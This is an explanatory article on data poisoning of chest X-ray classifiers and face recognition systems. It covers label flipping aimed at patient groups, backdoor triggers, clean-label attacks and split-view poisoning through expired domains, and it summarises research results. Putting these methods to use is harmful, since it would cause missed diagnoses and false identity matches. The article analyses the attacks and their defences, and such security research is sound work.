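# Data poisoning in medical imaging and facial recognition

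## How diagnostic and face recognition models learn, and what poisoning means

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data so that the trained model misbehaves. A poisoned model that reads chest X-rays might miss a case of pneumonia, and a poisoned face recognition system that checks identities at a door or a bank might match two different people. Both kinds of model learn from large collections of images, so anyone who can change the images, or the labels attached to them, has some influence over what the model does.

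### A chest X-ray classifier

A chest X-ray classifier takes an X-ray and returns a score between 0 and 1 for a finding such as pneumonia. It learns to do this from examples instead of following rules written by its developers. The developers collect X-rays that each have a label, such as 1 for pneumonia and 0 for no pneumonia. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its scores come close to the labels.

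The loss measures how far a score lies from its label. For a yes-or-no finding, developers commonly use binary cross-entropy. With y for the label and p for the score, the loss on one image is

−[ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

An X-ray labelled "pneumonia" has a loss of about 0.1 if the model gives it a score of 0.9, and about 2.3 if the score is 0.1. The training program computes the loss on a small batch of images, works out which way each parameter must move to reduce it, moves every parameter a little, and goes on to the next batch. Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, trained a pneumonia classifier this way, using a standard image network called DenseNet121, batches of 64 X-rays and 100 passes through the training images. The formula does not check whether the label y is correct, so a wrong label pulls the score towards the wrong answer just as strongly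 as a correct label would pull it towards the right one.

Many newer classifiers have two parts. A large pretrained model, often a foundation model that others adapt to their own tasks, turns each X-ray into a list of several hundred numbers, and a small classifier learns from labelled images to turn that list into a score. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) built 117 such chest X-ray classifiers for *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, one for each of 13 findings on each of nine public pretrained models. Some of the nine had been trained on images alone, some on images paired with text, and one on labelled X-rays. A hospital that adapts a pretrained model therefore depends on two training sets, and it may have assembled only the smaller one.

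The model reports a finding when its score is at or above a threshold. Developers usually choose the threshold on validation images, which they do not use to adjust the model's parameters. Kulkarni and colleagues chose it using Youden's J statistic, which is highest at the threshold with the greatest sum of sensitivity (the share of diseased patients the model flags) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it does not flag).

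For patient safety the most telling number is often the false negative rate, the share of patients with a disease whom the model classifies as healthy:

false negative rate = missed cases / (missed cases + detected cases)

The false negative rate equals one minus the sensitivity, and it depends on the threshold. In *Tri-Reader* (2026), a system for finding lung nodules on CT scans, the cancer classifier detected 397 of 417 cancers at a threshold of 0.10. It missed the other 20, a false negative rate of about 5%, and raised 725 false alarms. A higher threshold would cut the false alarms but miss more cancers.

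Accuracy, the share of all images that a model classifies correctly, can be high even when the false negative rate is very bad, because most patients in a typical test do not have the disease. *Cyst-X* (2025), a benchmark of MRI scans of pancreatic cysts, includes a model that reached 85.56% accuracy at an outside hospital but detected only 12.5% of the high-risk cases. No attacker had tampered with that model, but an attacker who poisons a model to cause missed diagnoses can escape notice for the same reason if it is judged by accuracy.

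### A face recognition system

Face recognition takes more steps. Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, describe a typical system as a chain of separate components:

1. A detector finds the face in the picture and marks landmarks such as the eyes.
2. An alignment step crops and turns the face so that the eyes always sit in the same place.
3. A liveness check, or antispoofing model, rejects printed photographs and replayed videos.
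4. A feature extractor turns the face into an embedding, a list of numbers (512 of them in the systems they tested) that allows comparison by distance.
5. A matcher compares the embedding with stored ones.

The stored embeddings come from enrolment, the step at which an operator records a person's reference face in the database. To verify a claimed identity, the system compares the new face with one enrolled embedding. To identify an unknown person, it searches all of them. A common measure of closeness is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, e₁ and e₂, and the system declares a match when

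(e₁ · e₂) / (‖e₁‖ ‖e₂‖) ≥ δ

Here too, someone has to choose the threshold δ. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system accepts as the same person. Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms* pairs it with the false non-match rate, the share of comparisons between two images of one person that the system rejects. Adjusting δ to lower one rate raises the other. An unpoisoned extractor that Le Roux and colleagues trained rejected 7.3% of genuine pairs at a false match rate of one in 1,000, and 15.3% at one in 10,000.

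The three models in the chain have separate training data and different kinds of labels. The detector is trained on boxes and landmarks, the liveness check on "live" or "spoof" labels, and the extractor on people's identities. During training, the extractor has an extra final layer that stores one direction in the 512-dimensional space for each person in the training set, but only the embedding is used after training. The loss falls as an embedding turns towards the direction for its own label and away from the others, and the widely used "large margin" losses require extra separation between people.

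The people in the training photographs are usually not the people whom a bank or an airport later enrols. Researchers call this open-set recognition, and it changes what poisoning can achieve. An X-ray model uses the same categories in the clinic as in training, so an attacker can target the "no pneumonia" label directly. An attacker who wants to impersonate a particular bank customer will probably find no label for that customer in the training set, but can change where the model places certain faces among the embeddings. Le Roux and colleagues point out that most earlier studies of face backdoors used closed-set classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of known people, and the results do not carry over directly to a modern system.

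### Poisoning in formal terms

Write the clean training set as n pairs (x, y), where x is an image and y its label. In the notation of Le Roux and colleagues, the attacker takes a fraction β of the pairs and replaces each with

(T(x), A(y))

where T is a change to the image and A a change to the label. Either may leave its input as it was. The fraction β is the poisoning rate, the share of the training set that the attacker has altered. An attacker who adds m new pairs to n clean ones, and replaces none, reaches a rate of m/(n + m).

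Not all published rates use this denominator. Kulkarni and colleagues, for instance, report the share of one patient group's pneumonia images whose labels they changed. If a group supplies 5% of the training images and a fifth of those show pneumonia, changing the labels of all its pneumonia images gives a rate of 100% by their measure but a β of 1%.

**Label flipping** changes the label but not the image, so T(x) = x while A(y) ≠ y. In an X-ray set, the attacker relabels pneumonia images from young patients as "no finding", and the loss then pushes the model to treat signs of pneumonia in young patients as healthy. In a face set, the attacker files photographs of one person under another person's name, and the loss then pulls the two people's embeddings together.

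A **backdoor** is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input carries a particular pattern, called the trigger. In the most common method, the attacker adds the trigger to some training images and changes their labels to one the attacker chooses. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, put a small bright square on some pneumonia X-rays and relabelled them as normal, so the model learned to associate the square with normal X-rays. For faces, Le Roux and colleagues added a pattern to photographs of random people and gave them all one identity. The feature extractor then places anyone who carries the pattern in the same region of the embedding space. If an accomplice enrols wearing the pattern, another person wearing it can later match as the accomplice.

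**A clean-label attack** changes the image but keeps a label that looks correct (A(y) = y). The attacker might add a pattern only to X-rays that really are normal, or only to photographs of one person under that person's own name. A radiologist or clerk who checked the labels would find nothing wrong. NIST, the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025) that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned samples. It still regards them as the more realistic threat, because many attackers can submit images but do not control the labels.

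An attack can be both "backdoor" and "clean-label", because the first term describes how the trained model behaves and the second describes what the poisoned data look like. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) calls backdoor attacks that also change labels "dirty-label", while Le Roux and colleagues call them "poison-label". Some clean-label attacks use no trigger, and the attacker instead picks in advance a few images for the finished model to get wrong.

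Researchers score a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered test inputs on which the model produces the output the attacker wants. For an X-ray model, Tamang counted only images that did not already belong to the attacker's chosen class. For a face extractor, Le Roux and colleagues used the false match rate among triggered faces, which is the share of pairs of different people, both carrying the trigger, that the system accepted as one person. A high rate for the extractor alone is weak evidence that the attack would work on the whole system, since a triggered face must first get past the detector and the liveness check.

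### Attacks on a finished model, and honest mistakes

An attacker can also leave training alone and alter the image that a trained model receives. NIST classifies this as evasion and calls the altered image an adversarial example. Evasion and poisoning can look the same from outside. In one of the first physical demonstrations of evasion, researchers printed eyeglass frames that made a face recognition system miss the wearer or mistake the wearer for someone else. They fitted the pattern on the frames to weaknesses the model already had. Glasses can also trigger a backdoor, and an ordinary pair may then be enough because the poisoned training data created the weakness. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) explain in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* that poisoning puts a false association into the model's parameters, where it stays for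 every later patient, while evasion manipulates one input at a time.

Recorded fraud against face recognition is evasion when it doesn't change the training data. NIST reports that the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, by people who wore masks or used deepfakes or pictures of others. Tampering with an enrolled photograph differs from both evasion and poisoning because it changes the image the system compares a face with, but not the model.

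Labels can also be wrong without an attacker. Matsuo, Nishio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, describe ChestX-ray14, a public set of 112,120 X-rays whose labels came from software that picked keywords out of radiology reports, and later work found noise in them. The notation above represents an accidental error and a deliberately flipped label the same way, as a pair (x, A(y)). Scattered mistakes look different from an attack on one group of patients, but accidental errors can also cluster if labelling software handles some patients' reports badly or doctors underdiagnose some groups, so the data alone may not show whether the errors were deliberate. Kulkarni and colleagues give the prevalence of such accidental errors as a reason why label poisoning may be hard to detect.

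The cases also differ in what they demand of an attacker:

| Case | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|
| Label flipping | The labels of some training images |
| Backdoor with changed labels | Some training images and their labels, and later the input, which must carry the trigger |
| Clean-label backdoor | Some training images but not their labels, and later the input |
| Evasion | The input to the finished model, usually with either knowledge of the model or the chance to query it |
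| Accidental label error | Nothing, as there is no attacker |

According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. Controlling the test data is easy in face recognition, because a person can wear the trigger. With an X-ray, someone has to get the trigger into the scan or its file. Label flipping doesn't require control of test data, so once the model is in use, it harms patients without any further action by the attacker.

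### Why an ordinary test can miss a backdoor

Developers evaluate a finished model on a test set, which is labelled data that they kept out of training. They usually create it by splitting one collection at random. Kulkarni and colleagues used about 70% of their X-rays for training, 10% for validation and 20% for the test. A model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger is called its clean accuracy, and a backdoor does not necessarily lower it.

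The reason lies in the loss. On a poisoned training set the average loss is

(1 − β) × (average loss on clean pairs) + β × (average loss on poisoned pairs)

With flipped labels, the two terms conflict because similar X-rays have opposite labels. With a backdoor, they hardly conflict because the trigger separates the poisoned images from the clean ones. A network can make both terms small by classifying ordinary X-rays correctly and giving the attacker's answer wherever the trigger appears. A test set without the trigger measures only performance on ordinary X-rays. In Tamang's experiment on very small X-ray images, poisoning 1% of the training set gave an attack success rate of 98.9%, while clean accuracy was 0.869, compared with 0.866 for an unpoisoned model. The attack is not always this hard to notice, since at 10% poisoning, average clean accuracy fell to 0.756 and varied widely between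 runs. Measuring the attack success rate requires images with the trigger, and outside the laboratory, testers do not know what the trigger is.

Flipped labels change the results on a clean test set more noticeably, but an average can still hide the change. If a targeted group makes up 5% of the diseased patients in the test set, and its false negative rate rises from 20% to 80%, the overall rate rises only from 20% to 23%.

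A test set from the same source may also be poisoned. If the attacker altered the collection before the developers split it, the test set contains roughly the same proportion of poisoned pairs as the training set, and the attacker's labels are used as the correct answers. A model that has learned the backdoor is then marked correct on every triggered image, even when it misses pneumonia in an image labeled "no finding".

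## Where the training images and labels come from, and who can change them

To alter a collection before its developers split it, an attacker needs access to the images or their labels. Many people handle a medical image before it reaches a training set, most of them inside a hospital. Face photographs in public training sets mostly come from the open web, often from pages that people outside the project control.

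### From the scanner to the training set

A technologist takes a chest X-ray to answer a clinical question. The scanner saves it in DICOM, a file format that stores the image with details of the patient and equipment, and sends it to the hospital's picture archiving and communication system (PACS). A radiologist opens it there and writes a report. Months or years later, a research team or company may export the image, remove the patient's name, attach a label and combine it with images from elsewhere.

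| Step | Who can change the image or label | What record can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Scan and archive | Technologists, archive administrators, vendors with remote access, intruders | The original file and the archive's access log |
| Report | The radiologist and anyone with editing rights | The signed report and its amendments |
| Export and de-identification | The analyst who runs the export, the author of the script | The script, and a key linking new patient numbers to old ones, which stays in the hospital |
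| Labelling | Radiologists, students, paid annotators, maintainers of report-reading software | The label file, sometimes with each annotator's answer |
| Pooling and publication | Anyone who combines, converts or re-uploads the set | Version numbers and file hashes on a well-run site, often nothing elsewhere |
| Training | The developers and administrators of their servers | The list of files and the training code |

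Most of these people need no special privileges to do harm. Abtahi and colleagues treat routine insider access as the main threat, and their list of insiders includes radiology technicians, pathology staff, data analysts and research coordinators. These people can add or alter cases during ordinary work without touching the model's code. In one scenario, which the paper presents as a projection and not a real event, an insider uses the connection between the archive and an AI system to make a pneumonia model miss disease in one demographic group.

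Outsiders can sometimes reach the archive too. *Navigating the unseen peril* (Maertens, Brykman and colleagues, 2024) cites a US Department of Health and Human Services estimate that weaknesses in imaging servers left more than 275 million images unsecured across 130 health systems. It also warns that attackers can falsify DICOM records. But the estimate doesn't show that an outsider could have replaced an image on those servers, or that anyone did.

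Most recorded attacks on health care involve ransomware or data breaches rather than data poisoning. The FBI counted 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches in the sector in 2025, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026). In the same article, Po-Hao Chen, who chairs the security committee of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, said that no published data exist on successful attacks against radiology departments. He also said that such attacks have increased exponentially since 2000, which is hard to check without the data. An intruder who can lock an archive for ransom could perhaps also alter its images, but that remains hypothetical.

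De-identification protects patients but makes images and labels harder to trace to their source. Whoever runs the export removes names and other identifying details, and may convert the DICOM files to ordinary JPEG or PNG pictures, which drops information such as the scanner's manufacturer. At The Cancer Imaging Archive, a US public repository, experts curate every collection and use scripts that remove protected information but keep the other metadata. By contrast, many re-uploaded datasets keep only the picture and a disease label, so an outsider who doubts the label cannot check it against the patient's record.

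Labels often come from people who never met the patient. *Copycats* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2024) lists clinical experts, doctoral students and paid annotators at technology companies as sources of labels. Doctors' annotations also differ from one another. Maertens and colleagues cite a review that found inconsistencies in two neurosurgical datasets, RESECT and BITE. These inconsistencies would probably affect any comparison of algorithms on those datasets.

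Experts are expensive, so some large X-ray sets, like ChestX-ray14, use labels that software extracted from radiologists' reports. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019) describes another such set, which covers more than 220,000 studies from one Boston hospital. One change to the software's rules could flip thousands of such labels at once. The hospital's source set, MIMIC-CXR, includes the reports, so an approved researcher can compare a doubtful label with the text behind it. Researchers can't make that check when a set is published without its reports.

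### Copies of medical datasets

Once a dataset is public, anyone can download it, change it and upload it again. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues traced what happened to the ISIC datasets, collections of skin photographs that researchers use to train melanoma detectors. The originals take up 38 gigabytes. In May 2024, Kaggle, a website where users share datasets, held 640 datasets related to ISIC, totalling 2.35 terabytes. Several popular versions, with about 13,000 downloads, lacked a source or a licence.

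The team also found 350 Kaggle datasets related to BraTS, a set of brain tumour scans, and 24 related to the mammography set INbreast, including one that its uploader described as a backup. A dataset called "ACDC lung" contained images of hearts. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, the team found a copy of MIMIC-CXR with no documentation, although the original is available only to people who sign a data use agreement.

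The uploaded copies make tampering harder to notice because many already contain cropped images or extra annotations. A developer who finds a difference from the original therefore has little reason to suspect an attack. None of this is evidence of poisoning, and most of the uploaders were probably careless or trying to help.

The original documentation clearly gave a patient identifier for each case in only 6 of the 10 most-cited medical sets. Without identifiers, developers can't keep a patient's images from ending up in both the training and test data, and the model may score well because it has memorised patients. They also can't tell whether a group of suspicious images belongs to one patient. Kaggle scores datasets on their documentation, but even sets with a score of 100% had problems, and some provenance entries were as vague as "uses internet sources".

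When datasets are pooled, the larger collection inherits these weaknesses. Maertens and colleagues describe "Frankenstein" datasets, which combine older datasets under a new name. A developer may train on one collection and test on another without knowing that both contain the same images. If some of those images are poisoned, the supposedly independent test set contains them too, as it could if the developer had randomly split one poisoned collection. Many datasets are available for pooling. *Project Imaging-X* (2026) surveys more than 1,000 open medical imaging datasets as possible training data for foundation models.

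Editors at PhysioNet, the site that hosts MIMIC-CXR, check each submission and can send it back if the documentation is incomplete. Jiménez-Sánchez and co-authors (2025) have put online a "living review" that links medical datasets to later research about them, so that users can learn of faults found after publication. *Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement* (2026) describes SonoCorpus, a pooled ultrasound collection whose makers publish a hash for every file. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if the file does, so users can confirm that their files match the makers' copies. The makers computed each hash when they took in the file, so it can't reveal an earlier change. The hashes also use MD5, an old function that cryptographers no longer trust against deliberate forgery.

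A dataset's owner may also alter it on purpose. In *X-Mark*, Kulkarni, Guo and Huang (2026) put a clean-label backdoor into a set of chest X-rays. A model trained on them outputs a chosen finding whenever a faint pattern appears, which lets the owner prove that someone used the data without permission. In a laboratory test on CheXpert, a public set of 224,316 X-rays, the pattern triggered the chosen finding in 100% of the marked test images, and accuracy on ordinary images did not fall. If a hospital trained a model on a marked copy, that model would contain the backdoor regardless of the owner's intentions.

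It is unclear how much these public copies affect products in clinical use. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues think commercial developers are unlikely to rely on open data alone, because they can buy images with better documentation and quality control. Buying images reduces the risk from anonymous re-uploads, but insiders who handled the images earlier could still have altered them, and outside researchers can't inspect a private collection.

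### Faces and names from the web

The identity labels in public face sets often come from a search engine. For *MS-Celeb-1M* (2016), Microsoft researchers started with a list of one million names and chose the 100,000 people who appeared most often on the web. They then retrieved about 100 images of each person from search engines and used the name they had searched for as the label.

This gives outsiders some influence over labels. Someone who publishes a photograph with the wrong name beside it may get it into the dataset if a search engine ranks it highly, without any access to Microsoft's files. This attack is hypothetical, but accidental errors of the same kind are well documented. Nearly 50% of the original MS-Celeb-1M was noise, according to *WebFace260M* (2022), which describes a later and larger face collection. Microsoft deliberately left the data uncleaned, partly to encourage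 research on learning from noisy labels.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *The Devil of Face Recognition is in the Noise*, sorted large samples of several face sets by hand and concluded that sets of more than a million images typically have over 30% noise. Models trained on a cleaned subset with only 20% of MS-Celeb-1M performed comparably to models trained on the full set. Labelling a photograph of one person in the dataset with another's name did more damage than adding a photograph of someone outside the dataset. As with X-ray labels, accidental errors this common could make a few deliberate ones hard to notice.

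Researchers usually clean such data before training, and the cleaning method gives someone else a way to influence the labels. For VGG-Face, another set built from search results, researchers assumed that the first 50 images for each name were correct and trained a classifier on them. The classifier then selected 1,000 images per person, which annotators approved in blocks. Anyone who could influence the first 50 results could therefore influence which other photographs stayed in the dataset. For WebFace260M, a model trained on the data cleans it automatically.

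Wang and colleagues instead had 50 annotators spend a month drawing boxes around the right faces in photographs from the film website IMDb. This left 1.7 million of 2 million images, with an estimated noise level below 2%. In an earlier trial, annotators who only answered yes or no made more mistakes than those who drew boxes. All these methods are designed to find photographs of the wrong person, not patterns added to photographs of the right one.

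Some large companies train on private photographs. Facebook researchers have described a set of 500 million images of 10 million people, and Google researchers have described one of 200 million images of 8 million people. A developer who uses in-house or licensed photographs at least knows who supplied them. However, a licence gives the developer the right to use a picture without guaranteeing that the name attached to it is correct.

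### MS-Celeb-1M after Microsoft withdrew it

Microsoft took the MS-Celeb-1M website down in April 2019, after press reports on who was using the faces. It later said it did this "because the research challenge is over". By June the whole dataset was available again on Academic Torrents, a file-sharing service for researchers, where it had been downloaded 44 times by 10 June (Harvey, 2021, *Microsoft Celeb*). That autumn, the organisers of a face recognition competition offered anyone a 25-gigabyte download of cropped faces from the dataset.

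Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, found five datasets derived from MS-Celeb-1M that still contained its original images. They also found 20 GitHub repositories with models trained on MS-Celeb-1M. In a 20% sample of papers that cited the dataset or its derivatives, they counted 54 uses in papers published in 2020, the year after the withdrawal.

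*An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) reports a later and much lower count, with only four projects still using the set in December 2022. But that search looked for repositories by the dataset's name, so it could easily miss cleaned copies under other names. One of these, MS1MV2, has 5.8 million images of 85,000 people, and its authors were still distributing it when Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues checked for *Beyond Real Faces* (2025). Google Dataset Search also lists a Kaggle copy, updated in December 2024, that its uploader describes as a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M.

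Borsukiewicz and colleagues list 13 training sets of real faces that were once public. The original creators still distribute only three of them, but the others often continue to circulate online.

The withdrawals were a response to privacy concerns, but they also affect security. A person who downloads the data from a stranger now has no official copy to compare it with. A cleaned version wouldn't match the original anyway, because its makers removed, cropped or regrouped images. Harvey and Peng et al. traced the copies for ethical reasons and did not test them for tampering, so their findings don't show whether anyone has poisoned one.

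### Datasets that consist of links

Some datasets are lists of labeled web addresses, and each user downloads the images separately. Maintainers publish them this way to save storage or to avoid copyright and privacy problems. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that the image at an address can change after the maintainer has checked it. They call an attack that exploits this "split-view poisoning", because the maintainer and a later user see different images.

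The cheapest way to replace training images is to buy expired domain names. When a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy it and put new pictures at the old addresses. The attacker can't edit the dataset's list of addresses and labels, so the labels stay the same. In a face dataset, the new owner therefore decides whose face appears under a given name.

Three of the datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined contain faces:

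| Dataset | Images | Share on expired domains | Share an attacker could control for $1,000 | Hashes published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG Face (2015) | 2.6 million | 3.70% | At least 0.17% | No |
| FaceScrub (2014) | 100,000 | 4.51% | At least 0.61% | Yes |
| PubFig (2010) | 60,000 | 6.48% | At least 0.32% | Yes, from version 1.2 |

For FaceScrub, $1,000 would have bought control of about 600 photographs. People were still downloading the datasets. The researchers bought a few expired domains for each and logged the requests, returning an error message instead of an image. They saw at least three downloads of VGG Face a month.

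They also searched two general collections of captioned images, CC3M and LAION-400M, for signs that someone had already carried out the attack, and found none. They did not search any of the face sets.

A hash stops this attack if the downloader checks it, because a replacement image won't match. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each of two datasets, FaceScrub and PubFig, and found only one per dataset that could verify the hashes.

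After the researchers warned the maintainers, six datasets began to include SHA-256 hashes, which are stronger than MD5 hashes. The researchers also gave img2dataset, the most popular download tool, an option to check the hashes. All six datasets are general collections such as LAION-400M, so the fix didn't cover the face datasets. VGG Face is no longer available from its original source, which presumably reduces new downloads but doesn't fix the lists already in circulation.

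Checking hashes also discards usable images. Of the 3.3 million images in CC3M in 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. The other 1.8 million had changed, often for harmless reasons such as resizing, and a strict check would reject them all.

The attack is much less suited to medical data. Carlini and colleagues did not study any medical datasets, and the ten that Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues examined are available as files from universities, public institutes or specialised sites. The face dataset MS-Celeb-1M also circulated as files. An intruder could achieve a similar result by replacing the files on a badly maintained host. Maertens and colleagues describe one university site for brain scans as outdated, full of dead links and vulnerable to attack. The attack could also affect medical developers indirectly, if they start from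 a general model that someone else trained on images from a list of links.

### Synthetic faces, borrowed models and new cases

Synthetic faces avoid several of these problems. A program generates many images of each fictional person and labels them itself, so no search engine is involved. Borsukiewicz and colleagues found 25 synthetic face datasets from 2018 to 2025, 16 of them public. Training on the best, a private set called VariFace, gave a recognition accuracy of 95.67%, compared with 94.70% for the real photographs of CASIA-WebFace. The best public set gave 93.52%.

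But most face generators were trained on real photographs, so the supply chain now includes those photographs and the generator. In *Losing Control*, Lapid and Dubin (2025) poisoned add-ons for an image generator in the laboratory, partly with celebrity faces, so that the generator produced an image of their choosing when a trigger was present. They note that anyone can upload such add-ons to Hugging Face with little or no checking. They did not train a recognition model on the generated images, so their experiment doesn't show whether the poison would carry over to one.

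Some information about a pretrained model's training data is lost the first time developers pass the model on. Peng and colleagues found that only 3 of 21 repositories with models trained on MS-Celeb-1M kept the dataset's restriction to non-commercial research. A single supplier can also have many customers. Abtahi and colleagues describe a scenario in which one poisoned medical foundation model reaches between 50 and 200 institutions. In federated learning, each hospital keeps its images to itself, so the others can't inspect its labels.

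Hospitals may also retrain a model on their own recent cases. The images and reports then come from daily work, and everyone who can edit them has some influence on the next version. Abtahi and colleagues imagine a group that plants false records before retraining by booking fake patient visits and reciting scripted histories. They estimate the cost at $50,000 to $200,000, but know of no precedent and give the scenario their lowest confidence rating. Faking a medical history this way would also be easier than faking an X-ray.

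Retraining can also go wrong without an attacker. Suppose radiologists see the model's answer before they write their reports, and software then turns those reports into labels. When a radiologist accepts a wrong answer, it enters the next training set as a correct label, backed by a signed report.

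## How changed labels make a chest X-ray model miss disease in one group of patients

An attacker can aim label flipping at one group of patients, such as women or children. Changing some or all of that group's "pneumonia" labels to "no finding" can make a chest X-ray model miss the disease in that group, often with little effect on other patients.

### Why the damage stays mostly in one group

Suppose the attacker flips a share r of the group's pneumonia labels at random. Among X-rays from that group with equally clear signs of pneumonia, a share 1 − r still has the label 1, and the rest now has the label 0. The average binary cross-entropy over these X-rays is

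−[ (1 − r) log p + r log(1 − p) ]

and it is lowest at p = 1 − r. If the attacker flips a quarter of the labels, the best score for an unmistakable pneumonia falls from about 1 to 0.75. If the attacker flips three-quarters, it falls to 0.25, and a model with a threshold of 0.5 calls the patient healthy. Missed cases can therefore rise slowly at first and then sharply, as the scores cross the threshold. Less obvious cases start with lower scores and cross it sooner.

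The model can only apply this lower score to one group if the image shows which group the patient belongs to. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, write the relation between image and label as a weighted average over the groups:

P(y | x) = Σₐ P(y | x, a) · P(a | x)

Here P(a | x) is the probability that X-ray x comes from group a, and P(y | x, a) is the probability of label y for such an X-ray within that group. If the image reveals the patient's group, one of the weights P(a | x) is close to 1, and the model in effect learns a separate rule for each group. If the image contains no information about the group, the model applies the same weighted average of those rules to every patient. Suppose one group supplies 5% of the pneumonia cases and all of them are relabelled. If the images reveal the group, the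 score for its clear pneumonia cases drops to about 0. If they contain no information about it, clear pneumonia cases from every group score about 0.95, and the attack does almost no harm.

Jones and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' sex, race (white or non-white) and age (under 60 or not) from the chest X-rays in CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. The networks did this well, with AUCs from 0.92 to 0.99. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a random member of one group a higher score than a random member of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

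They then changed 25% of one group's disease labels to "healthy" in eleven combinations of dataset and patient attribute. For each combination they trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the originals, and tested all of them on unaltered labels. Accuracy did not fall significantly where networks recognised the group poorly, as in photographs of skin and the retina. In chest X-rays it fell mainly for the group with the altered labels. When the researchers altered women's labels in MIMIC-CXR, accuracy for men also fell, possibly because a model that learns a separate rule for each sex has fewer images for each rule.

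Zheng, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Medical AI*, tested the same idea by removing the information about the group. They used CT scans from a lung cancer screening trial, which a foundation model had turned into lists of 1,408 numbers. A simple classifier could predict a patient's sex from those numbers with 99.4% accuracy. When the team flipped the cancer labels of one sex, the gap in sensitivity between men and women came close to 1, the largest possible. After they trained a second network to remove information about age and sex, the gap never exceeded 0.046. This supports the explanation, but a small gap doesn't show that the attack failed. By the formula above, a model that can't tell the sexes apart spreads the damage over both, which keeps the gap small.

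### The experiment on 17 groups of patients

Kulkarni and colleagues tested the attack on the pneumonia labels of 26,684 frontal chest X-rays that the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) had released for a competition. They attacked 17 groups one at a time: two sexes, five age bands and the ten combinations of sex and age. For each group they flipped 0, 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the labels. They repeated every experiment on five different splits of the data.

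Kulkarni and colleagues flipped labels in the training and validation images, as an attacker would if they reached the dataset before the developers split it. They left the test labels unchanged. They also tested the models on X-rays from other hospitals, 191,023 from CheXpert and 230,711 from MIMIC-CXR. Those datasets label findings differently, so the team counted X-rays labeled "consolidation", "lung opacity" or "pneumonia" as positive.

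To compare groups they defined a vulnerability score, ν. For each flip rate r, they compared the group's false negative rate with the rate for all patients, and fitted the logistic curve

f(r) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α − νr))

A positive ν means that the group does worse relative to everyone as r rises, and a larger ν means a steeper curve. The fit seems to have used only whether a group did worse than average, although the paper describes the fitted quantity as the difference between the two rates. The fitting formula is the one for yes-or-no outcomes, and when the attack targeted women, the scores for women and men were exact opposites, 3.91 and −3.91. If so, ν measures how reliably flipping labels moves a group from better than average to worse, not how many more patients the model misses. The score of −3.91 also doesn't mean that the model got better at finding pneumonia in men, because with only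 two groups, one must be below the average whenever the other is above it.

The table gives ν for each targeted group. The first three columns are for DenseNet121, the network in the main experiment, and the last two are for other networks tested on the RSNA images.

| Targeted group | RSNA | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | ResNet50 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 3.59 | 3.10 | 3.40 | 4.31 | 5.48 |
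| Women | 3.91 | 3.18 | 3.12 | 3.70 | 3.46 |
| Age 0–20 | 3.85 | −0.87 | −0.08 | 3.07 | 3.37 |
| Age 20–40 | 3.11 | 2.03 | 1.48 | 1.82 | 2.47 |
| Age 40–60 | 0.94 | 1.90 | 1.70 | 1.49 | 1.62 |
| Age 60–80 | 2.54 | 2.45 | 2.41 | 2.58 | 2.65 |

Kulkarni and colleagues describe women as more vulnerable than men, but men were more vulnerable in the other two networks, so the difference probably depends more on the network than on the patients. The age results were more consistent, with the youngest group the most vulnerable and the 40–60 group the least in all three networks. They drew no conclusion about patients over 80, because the test set contained only 50 images of them.

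The attack also affected groups similar to the targeted one. Flipping labels of patients aged 60 to 80 raised missed cases among those aged 40 to 60 (ν = 1.74). Flipping boys' labels affected girls (2.45), and flipping girls' labels affected boys (1.99) but apparently not the girls themselves (−0.18). The last result is hard to take at face value because the test set had only 137 images of girls and young women up to 20, and because a group on which the model already performed worse than average before the attack could score near zero however many more cases the model then missed.

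### Attacks on children in a test set without children

Most of the damage carried over to the other hospitals' X-rays. The clear exception was the youngest group, whose ν fell from 3.85 on the RSNA images to −0.87 on CheXpert and −0.08 on MIMIC-CXR. Kulkarni and colleagues attribute this to the absence of children from both datasets.

Their own table lists 1,702 CheXpert images and 1,489 MIMIC-CXR images in the 0–20 band. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 103 CheXpert images and no MIMIC-CXR images in the band from 0 to 18, which suggests that nearly all of the "0–20" patients were 18 or older. They look like adults on an X-ray, and the model treated them much like the group aged 20 to 40.

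A hospital that tests a model on an outside collection of X-rays could therefore approve a model that misses pneumonia in children if the collection contains only adults, however large it is.

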